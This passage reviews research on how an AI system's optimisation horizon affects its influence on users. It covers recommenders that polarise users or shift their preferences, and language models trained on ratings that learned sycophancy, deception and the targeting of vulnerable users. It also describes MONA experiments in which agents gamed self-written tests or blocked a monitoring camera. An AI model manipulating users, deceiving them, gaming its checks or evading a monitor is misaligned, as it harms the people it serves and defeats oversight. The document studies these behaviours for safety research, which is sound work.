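Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using discount factors (gamma) of 0 and 0.99. The simulated histories were only ten steps long, so at gamma = 0.99 the last reward still had 91% of its full weight, and the recommender was maximising something close to the undiscounted sum of rewards.

To judge the resulting shifts, the researchers compare them with a "natural" shift, which they define as the one a user would undergo if the recommender showed content at random. They treat random recommendation as an approximation to having no recommender. But a random feed still influences users, because it reflects whatever content exists. If nine in ten videos on a site were gossip, a user with a random feed would watch a lot of gossip. In this simulation the content is spread evenly, and the random feed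 moves users away from the region that the trained recommenders push them towards.

The researchers then scored every chosen item three times: by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones, and by those the user would have had with the random feed. For example, an item that scores 1 with a user at 270° would have scored −0.77 with the same user at 130°. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions.

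| recommender | gamma | score by current preferences (engagement) | score by initial preferences | score by natural preferences | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | 0 | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| long-horizon | 0.99 | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| myopic, penalised | 0 | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| long-horizon, penalised | 0.99 | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31% and lowered the sum by 35%. The gap between the first two scores measures how much better the items suit users' changed preferences than their initial ones. By this measure, the longer horizon roughly doubled the shift, from 3.7 points with the myopic recommender to 7.6. The myopic recommender also drew users in the same direction, though much less strongly, so setting gamma to 0 reduced the influence but did not remove it.

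The penalty subtracts part of this gap, and part of the corresponding gap for natural preferences, from the reward. With E for engagement and I and N for the scores by initial and natural preferences, subtracting a third of each gap gives

$$E - \tfrac{1}{3}(E-I) - \tfrac{1}{3}(E-N) = \tfrac{1}{3}(E+I+N)$$

which is the equal weighting that the researchers used. The myopic recommender's sum was 40% lower than that of the penalised long-horizon one. This figure is weaker evidence than the 35%, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the very sum on which it is judged. Neither of the unpenalised recommenders had that advantage. The penalty also lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, a loss that the paper calls slight.

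With the penalty, lengthening the horizon raised the sum by 24%. The same change in gamma was therefore harmful without the penalty but beneficial with it, at least by the researchers' own metric. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of their penalised myopic recommender somewhat arbitrary, since it can't look ahead to avoid later penalties. It even got more total engagement than the myopic recommender trained on engagement alone.

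As a side effect, the penalty increases the reward when items suit users' initial preferences better than their current ones. This happens in the last row of the table, where the scores are 6.21 for initial preferences and 5.28 for current ones. The gap is negative, so subtracting it adds to the reward. A recommender trained this way could keep serving people's former tastes after they had moved on for reasons of their own. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is partly why they include natural shifts in the objective.

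### Estimating preferences from choices

A real service couldn't calculate these scores directly, because it doesn't know its users' preferences or how they change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate both from 7,500 simulated histories, which contained only the feeds and the users' choices. The network outputs a probability for each possible preference at the next step. The choice formula uses these probabilities to predict what the user will pick, and training adjusts the network to improve that prediction. By repeating the prediction step by step, the researchers can simulate how users would respond to a recommender before anyone deploys it.

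The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. It needed a formula for how users choose, but it still worked when that formula was moderately wrong.

The researchers then used the network in place of the original users to train new long-horizon recommenders. On the original users, the penalised recommender scored a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but gave the more manipulative recommender more than twice its true score. The histories used to train the network came mostly from random or nearly random feeds, which may explain why it was less accurate about a recommender that strongly shifted users in one direction. A company that relied on such estimates before deployment could underestimate how much a manipulative recommender would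 shift its users' preferences.

### Polarising users to win their clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender of political news. They first argue that a causal influence diagram of the system must include the user's hidden opinions. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records of them, but they will react differently to an article on federal politics. When the diagram includes the users' hidden opinions, it allows an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, as in Everitt and colleagues' example.

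Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of influence user tampering. They call it learnable if changing a user's opinions would raise the recommender's expected reward. A recommender exploits it if its policy differs from the one it would have learned through the same training with users whose opinions it couldn't affect.

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is modelled as three click probabilities, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. When the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the result at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same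 way, and centrists don't react. This rule simplifies findings by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender earned 1 point per click and learned by Q-learning with a discount factor (gamma) of 0.999. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a version of Q-learning without a neural network because it converges to the best policy with enough experience. A neural-network version might have settled on a harmless policy even when a manipulative one would have scored higher.

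For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the interaction, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on. It then showed left-wing items for the second half, when the users had become more likely to click on them. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly got centrist items. The pattern also appeared with four users the recommender hadn't been trained on, and each time the researchers retrained the recommender.

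Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation calls for a comparison with a policy trained on users whose opinions stay fixed, but they didn't train one. Their evidence is the second phase, in which the recommender gives up clicks by showing people what they like least, which is difficult to explain except as exploitation.

The size of the gain is less clear. The researchers compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the interaction and then sticks to the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training settled on polarising users even though other policies got nearly as many clicks. But the baseline isn't harmless either, because about three of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side. We therefore can't tell from this comparison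 how many clicks polarisation itself added.

They also ran the experiment at only one value of gamma. One can still work out roughly how the result would depend on the horizon. Suppose the polarising factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that it is dealing with a strong left user. Showing a right-wing item loses 0.3 expected clicks now and raises the chance of every later left-wing click by a tenth. The best plan shows all the right-wing items first:

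| recommendations counted | right-wing items in the best plan | expected clicks | expected clicks with left-wing items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 7 | 18.0 | 12.0 |

The polarising plan starts to get more clicks than the non-polarising one when the horizon reaches nine recommendations, or 17 with a factor of 1.05. The gain is small just above the threshold, but at 30 recommendations the polarising plan gets 50% more clicks. A recommender that first had to discover the user's leanings would gain less.

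The simulation's rule for how users' opinions change matters as much as the horizon. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, Sparr (2022) simulated users who are repelled by views far from their own, as in the previous experiment, but are also attracted to nearby ones. Most of the thesis studies agents rewarded for polarising or depolarising users, and those experiments can't show the effect of a longer horizon. An agent rewarded for any click drew users towards two moderate positions and left fewer of them with extreme views.

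### Narrowing without foresight

The myopic recommender on the circle changed its users' preferences even though it gained nothing from the change. Simulations of feedback loops show how large such changes can become. In these simulations, a recommender responds to users' clicks, its recommendations alter their interests, and their new interests determine what it recommends next.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate a user with a separate level of interest in each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at a time, and the user is more likely to click on the more interesting ones. For about half of the items, each click slightly raises the user's interest and each failure to click slightly lowers it. (For the others, clicks reduce interest.) If interest in an item of the first kind happens to rise, the user clicks on it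 more often, which raises interest further. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in such an item rises or falls without limit if the recommender keeps showing it.

Two of their recommenders come close to a comparison of horizons. The "Oracle" is given the user's exact current interests and shows the five items that rank highest, as a myopic system with perfect information would. The "Optimal Oracle" chooses the items for which clicks increase interest fastest, which maximises clicks in the long run. Over 5,000 steps, the Optimal Oracle changed the user's interests fastest by a wide margin, and the Oracle came second. Two learning algorithms that sometimes try unfamiliar items were slower, and random recommendation was slowest.

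Both oracles and both learning algorithms soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to about five items. The Oracle, like the myopic jazz recommender described earlier, has no instrumental control incentive on the user's interests, but those interests still became extreme. Even random recommendations slowly changed them, because in this model any self-reinforcing item changes the user's interests if the user sees it often enough.

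Adding new items slowed the drift most. When Jiang and colleagues added items at a steady rate, interests stopped drifting under random recommendation and under both learning algorithms, which kept trying the new items. The drift continued under both oracles. For this kind of influence, a myopic recommender that always shows the current favourites can therefore do more damage than a less accurate one that explores.

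*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports a related effect across several simulated systems. When a recommender learns from clicks shaped by its own earlier recommendations, users' behaviour becomes more alike without a matching gain in how useful the recommendations are. This does not show that users' tastes converged, since people who see the same items may click on the same items while their tastes stay different.

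Even a recommender that doesn't learn can influence its users. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the platform follows a fixed policy, and users who always click at the same rate end up furthest from their original opinions, while those who steadily click less return to them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), clicking less as a defence reduces the user's drift, but the user eventually stops clicking and so loses the value of the content. As with clickbait, only a recommender with a long enough horizon would take those lost clicks into account.

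### How much depends on the assumed users

Carroll and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans both built their simulations so that a recommender can get more reward by changing its users. Theory already implies that an optimal policy with a long enough horizon would do this. The experiments show that ordinary learning algorithms can learn to do it from clicks or engagement, without any built-in information that preferences can change. The simulations can't show that real people change in the same way or by the same amount. The horizon at which manipulation starts to increase reward depends on parameters such as the polarising factor, and neither team estimated these from real users.

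Building the simulator from real records solves only part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) examined KuaiSim, a simulator based on logs from the video service Kuaishou, and found that clicks varied little from user to user, while "likes" depended more on individual preferences. A recommender rewarded for clicks in such a simulator would gain little by changing anyone's tastes, whatever its horizon. If it didn't manipulate users, the reason might be the simulator more than the algorithm.

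*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests a learned model of users by editing their histories. When the researchers changed a user's five-star ratings in a favourite category to one star, the model's predicted engagement changed accordingly. This confirms that the model's predictions depend on a user's history, but the test doesn't measure whether more recommendations would change the real person's taste. The paper calls the model a proxy for reward and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

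Another gap, which is easier to fill, is that Carroll and colleagues compared only two values of gamma, 0 and 0.99. Influence that increases the agent's return only at intermediate horizons would not show up at these values. Experiments at many values would show whether influence rises gradually with gamma, jumps at a threshold or later falls again. The simulator in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), which models workers whose trust in health advice changes as they receive it, already lets researchers vary the horizon. Computing time needn't be an obstacle, since Carroll and colleagues trained each of their recommenders in under half an hour on a laptop.

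## Experiments with language models trained on user feedback

Carroll and colleagues compared discount factors in simulated recommenders, but researchers who train language models seldom do. Most train on ratings of single replies, which makes the horizon short. Their experiments therefore mainly show what kinds of influence a nearly myopic model can learn.

### Why ratings make the horizon short

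Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the standard definition of this reward, a function that takes one prompt and one response and returns a number. With x for the prompt and y for the reply, training maximises the expected value of

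$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to the reply, and β sets the penalty for departing from the original. The prompt can include the whole conversation so far, but nothing in the formula depends on what the user says or does next. If one reply is one step, the horizon is 1.

*Position* (2026), which advocates optimising language models for users' well-being, argues that ratings from single sessions favour replies that feel supportive at the time, often because they agree with the user. It supports this claim with reasoning and a press account of one user's decline, but does not test it experimentally.

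A rating can still depend on a forecast, since someone who gives a thumbs up to shopping advice is partly guessing how the purchase will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) calls this foresight and points out that the advice itself has shaped the guess. Because the rater reads the reply before judging it, the reply can change the rater's beliefs or mood before the only reward arrives. A horizon of one reply removes the reward for influencing later ratings, but not the reward for influencing the current one. Approval-based methods such as MONA could have the same weakness if the overseer's forecast relies on what the model has told them.

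### Three ways to win a good rating

A model can get a higher rating than it deserves by exploiting a preference the user already has, misleading the user about an outcome, or changing what the user will want. A short optimisation horizon affects each of these behaviours differently, and so does collecting the rating later.

| what the model does | example | can an immediate rating reward it? | likely effect of waiting for a later rating |
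|---|---|---|---|
| exploits an existing preference | agrees with an extreme opinion | yes | small, unless the user comes to regret it |
| misleads about an outcome | claims that a failed booking succeeded | yes | lower reward, once the user finds out |
| changes what the user will want | turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | only if he changes before he rates | higher reward, because the changed Bob gives it |

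In the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, a false belief about a booking is also a change in the preference state θ. The distinction between false beliefs and changed preferences still matters in practice, because a traveller without a ticket will discover the mistake at the airport, but the converted Bob will have no comparable way to discover that his new preferences are wrong.

### Training on simulated thumbs up

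*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when its users' ratings are the reward. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

| setting | replies per conversation | the simulated user | what the model learned |
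|---|---|---|---|
| therapy | 1 | wants approval for a harmful habit | to encourage the habit |
| political questions | 1 | reveals an opinion in the question | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| booking | 2 | wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| advice | 2 | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the drawbacks |

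In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

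Conversations in the booking and advice settings had two replies, and the researchers scored each conversation as a whole. Every reply in a selected conversation then counted as a good or bad example, so the first reply got full credit for the rating of the second. The horizon in these settings was therefore two replies, without discounting.

The paper is inconsistent about how the two ratings were combined, describing a sum in one appendix and an average in another. The difference matters because simulated users could leave early, so a sum would reward the model for keeping them talking. For example, if one user gives a single reply 8 points and leaves, while another stays and gives two replies 6 points each, the second conversation has a lower average (6 rather than 8) but a higher sum (12 rather than 8).

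The advice setting comes closest to the delayed influence in the theory. The model's first reply affects whether the user goes ahead with an activity such as gambling. The simulation assumes that users who go ahead enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but some real users may enjoy a harmful activity at first. Williams and colleagues don't report a run in which each reply got credit only for its own rating, so we can't tell how much of the manipulation depended on the second reply.

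In the therapy and political settings, the horizon was one reply, and the model still learned to encourage drug use and theft. A myopic objective therefore didn't prevent it from exploiting what users already wanted to hear, because doing so, like clickbait, earns an immediate reward.

Williams and colleagues call such behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing a user's values. They did not test for tampering, so their results can't show whether a short horizon would have prevented it.

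The researchers also trained models on conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. These runs are weak evidence about whether longer horizons increase manipulation, because a model that can't learn a task won't learn to manipulate people in it.

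### Finding the users who can be exploited

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who did reward it, with users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving properly with the rest.

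A simple calculation shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains G points with a gameable user and loses L points with anyone else. If the model can't tell them apart, the harmful reply increases its average reward only if

$$0.02\,G > 0.98\,L$$

so G must be more than 49 times L. If the model can tell them apart, it can give the harmful reply to gameable users alone and gain at any share above zero.

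The model identified gameable users from background notes that described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In further tests, it could also identify them by their favourite colour when the researchers made this coincide with being gameable. When users were hard to tell apart from their first message, the model struggled in conversations with one reply but succeeded in those with two. When the first messages were identical, it could distinguish users only by what they said later, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. Longer interactions are therefore dangerous partly because they reveal more about the user, and a myopic agent can use this information too.

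In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned aims beyond its training horizon. Williams and colleagues asked a model from the therapy setting to explain its motives before replying to a man addicted to methamphetamine. It wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", although its training had never rewarded a return visit. This doesn't show that the model had a long-term goal, because the prompt asked for progressively deeper reasons, and the researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. More often, the model justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

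### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

They then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions were to treat hiding it as deception.

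In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained. Even when a filter limits how harmful each example can be, repeated training can push behaviour in the direction the examples share.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely reflected the change in the models' behaviour. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. Models also trained on safety data sometimes scored better than the original model, although they still encouraged harmful habits.

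The main limitation is that a language model simulated every user. Williams and colleagues argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users gave gameable ratings. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o sycophancy episode of 2025 raised similar concerns about a deployed chatbot. None of this evidence shows how common gameable ratings are.

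### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested whether collecting users' ratings later would make a chatbot more honest. In their main simulation, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or none.

With immediate feedback, the customer rates the chatbot right after deciding. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates the chatbot after a simulator reveals whether the product has the required feature. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the simulator. The researchers trained the chatbot, Llama-2-7b, either with PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

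They measured true utility separately from the ratings. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| training method | when the customer rates | average rating (from −1 to 1) | true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
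| PPO | after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Yet at least 71% of them must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed, since only such purchases score below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Hindsight feedback removed much of the reward for these false claims.

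The researchers also tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8b, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. One version was trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Right after their decision, participants rated the versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once they learned how their purchases had turned out, the ratings were 2.65 for immediate feedback and 3.71 for hindsight. Regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for hindsight. Participants chose from prepared questions and made no real purchases, so the study is better evidence about misleading product advice than about free conversation.

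Hindsight works because the chatbot can raise a customer's expectations of a television but can't change its features. The simulator predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation, so its predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias them in its own favour. Even with the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, true utility with PPO reached 0.12.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer view of the outcome makes the comparison between two chatbots more accurate. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the error in the estimated difference in utility is at most

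$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With gamma at 0.9 and a range of 1 point, the limit falls from 9 points at N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, to 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50.

The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. The shopping experiment meets this assumption because the customer wants 8K resolution throughout, but Bob's case does not, because his conversion reverses his rating of conspiracy material. Hindsight feedback would therefore strengthen the incentive to convert him, unless the rating were still based on his original preferences.

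Users may also give a delayed rating before the harm appears. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, users rated the second reply after acting on the first, so they had some hindsight, but the simulation covered only the pleasant start of a harmful activity. Someone who started smoking on a model's advice might rate that advice highly after a week but poorly after twenty years.

### Rewards that look several turns ahead

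Another way to extend the horizon is to score a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM* to train a model to ask useful questions. A clarifying question earns little reward under ordinary RLHF because it doesn't yet solve the user's problem, but it can earn more when the score includes later turns.

For each possible reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They then scored the whole conversation on task success and engagement, minus a penalty for length. On a document-writing task, they compared look-ahead windows of zero, one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally gave better documents and more efficient conversations, but simulating more turns took more computation, and the researchers judged two turns to be the best compromise.

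In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it also asked unnecessarily in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

The window comparison is close to a clean test of the horizon, because the reward had the same components at a window of zero as at longer windows. However, Wu and colleagues did not measure deception or changes in what users believed or wanted. Part of their reward also compares the finished work with a fixed goal, such as a particular article that the simulated user is trying to write. A model that persuaded the user to want a different article would score worse on this part. The experiment therefore shows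 that a longer horizon can help when the goal stays fixed, but it does not test what happens when the user's current preferences set the reward.

### Return visits, beliefs and changing preferences

Some newer work extends the reward beyond a single conversation. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour over different periods, from agreeing in the next few messages to returning days later. They used weighted sums of these predictions to choose between possible replies.

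Choosing replies by predicted return visits alone produced less than half the retention gain of using a mixture of 26 signals, because a single reply hardly changed the predicted chance that a user would come back. Aiming only for the user's agreement achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. These figures come from simulated conversations and a separate model that predicts retention. In earlier comparisons where both simulation and live use showed a significant change, the two agreed on its direction 86% of the time.

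The result weakens the hope that a longer horizon will discourage sycophancy. A longer horizon would do so if flattered users eventually left, but conversations with more agreement had higher predicted retention. Replies chosen to please users also drew shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. They therefore combined agreement with other signals, such as whether users gained insight, and report that the resulting chatbot increased retention in a live test. They defend retention as a goal because people must return to benefit, and because use of Ash is associated with improvement in depression symptoms. But retention alone can't show whether a user has benefited or become dependent.

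The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because agreement and return visits measure different things as well as occurring at different times.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs more directly in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, using simulated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, for instance to view a house. After each message, a language model estimated what the listener believed about the house, and the researchers measured how far this was from the facts. An older measure counts any change of belief, so it would score an honest correction as deception. A model trained over several turns with a reward that penalised deception was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. Multi-turn training can therefore reduce deception if the reward targets it, but the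 result leaves open what a longer horizon does when the reward is the listener's approval. The measure also tracks only what a buyer believes about the house, not what kind of house the buyer wants.

Users' preferences do change in other recent work, but the model doesn't cause the change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learns a simulated user's preferences from follow-up messages. After 250 interactions, the researchers reverse those preferences, for example from concise and casual replies to detailed and professional ones, and test how well the model adapts. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents over many turns against a learned simulator of users and rewards them for completing tasks.

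None of these experiments both varies the horizon with the reward held fixed and measures users' beliefs or preferences before and after. Researchers could adapt the advice setting of Williams and colleagues to do this, training one model with each reply credited only for its own rating and another with each reply credited for all later ratings too. They could ask the simulated users what they want before and after each conversation, and score the replies by both sets of answers. As with simulated recommenders, the outcome would depend on how readily the researchers let those users change.

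## Tests of methods that keep far-sighted behaviour without rewarding influence

The designer of a tutor or a therapy chatbot usually wants the foresight of a long optimisation horizon without rewarding the agent for changing users. One method, MONA, cuts the horizon to a single step and gets the foresight from an overseer. Another, path-specific objectives, keeps the horizon long but excludes any reward that the agent gains through changes in users' preferences. Researchers have tested both methods on small problems, but only the tests of path-specific objectives included users, all of them simulated.

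### A short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories is similar, because the first exposure loses points and only the later ones make up for it.

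Training has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward.
2. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without using what actually happens next.
3. The training algorithm adds this forecast, called approval, to the immediate reward and adjusts the agent's choice of that action using this sum alone.

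In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where T is the last step. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with the approval, r^A, and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward. The optimisation horizon is one step, but the agent can still learn to act for distant ends that the overseer foresees. Reward tweaking also adds the value of the future to the present reward, but it derives that value from the later rewards themselves.

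The tutor described earlier loses 10 points by setting a dull exercise, but the exercise makes the later steps worth 99 points more at gamma = 0.99. Under MONA, the tutor would set the exercise as long as the teacher overseeing it foresaw at least a little over 10 of those 99 points.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show what an agent has an incentive to control. When choosing an action, a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state that the action produces and on the reward and approval for that step, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive on all of them. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a user to give better ratings next week, though it still gains by persuading the overseer that its present action is wise.

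### Tests on code, loans and a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which an agent can raise its measured reward with a multi-step trick. In the two settings with language models, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the second step counted towards the choice made at the first.

In the coding setting, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

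After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. These results are averages over ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they believe this instruction affected what it explored in training.

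In a loan application setting, ordinary training led the model to base decisions on information it was supposed to leave out, but training with MONA did not.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has 50 steps, loses 0.01 points per step and earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both boxes. The second box adds 1 point, and even 49 extra steps would lose only 0.49, so blocking the camera raises the total whenever the agent has time to deliver both boxes.

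To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the long-run value of each position for a policy that delivers one box in the intended way. They varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to 50. With accurate approval, the myopic agent behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any blocking. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to deliver even one box, but they avoided blocking the camera better than agents with very inaccurate approval.

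The researchers also made it harder to block the camera by requiring two or three boxes. The more boxes this took, the longer the horizon could be before agents did it. The theory of influence predicts the same pattern for changes in a user that take many steps. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer won't usually know how many steps an unwanted strategy needs.

The researchers tested whether a shorter horizon works only by making an agent less likely to discover during training that it can block the camera. They started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it unlearned this about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour. MONA had therefore changed what training rewarded, as well as what the agent explored.

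In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the published code and tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. The learned overseer uses two classifiers, one to predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belongs to the trick. Its approval is the difference between the two predictions.

| training (with PPO) | runs that used the trick | runs that behaved as intended |
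|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from result files that the original team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The agent used no tricks in that run, but this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely delivers one box is unlikely to manage the harder trick. This overseer also had to learn what the trick looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the trick.

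### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer in MONA must not base its approval on the observed consequences of an action. In another version of the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model complete the task after the agent's first step and used the resulting score as approval. The unwanted strategy came back because the agent learned to steer the frozen model's decision.

The MONA researchers order the possible kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. A more permissive overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. The risk rises when the overseer delegates the forecast to a stronger predictor or simulates the outcome. If the overseer runs the whole task and adds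 up the rewards it observes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Bob's case shows how this could reward influence even at a horizon of one step. Suppose his session has three steps, and the overseer waits to see how he rates the last two. If the agent converts him at the first step and continues, it receives −100 points immediately and 200 points of approval, for a total of 100. Leaving him alone yields 10 points immediately and 20 points of approval, for a total of 30, so the myopic agent converts him.

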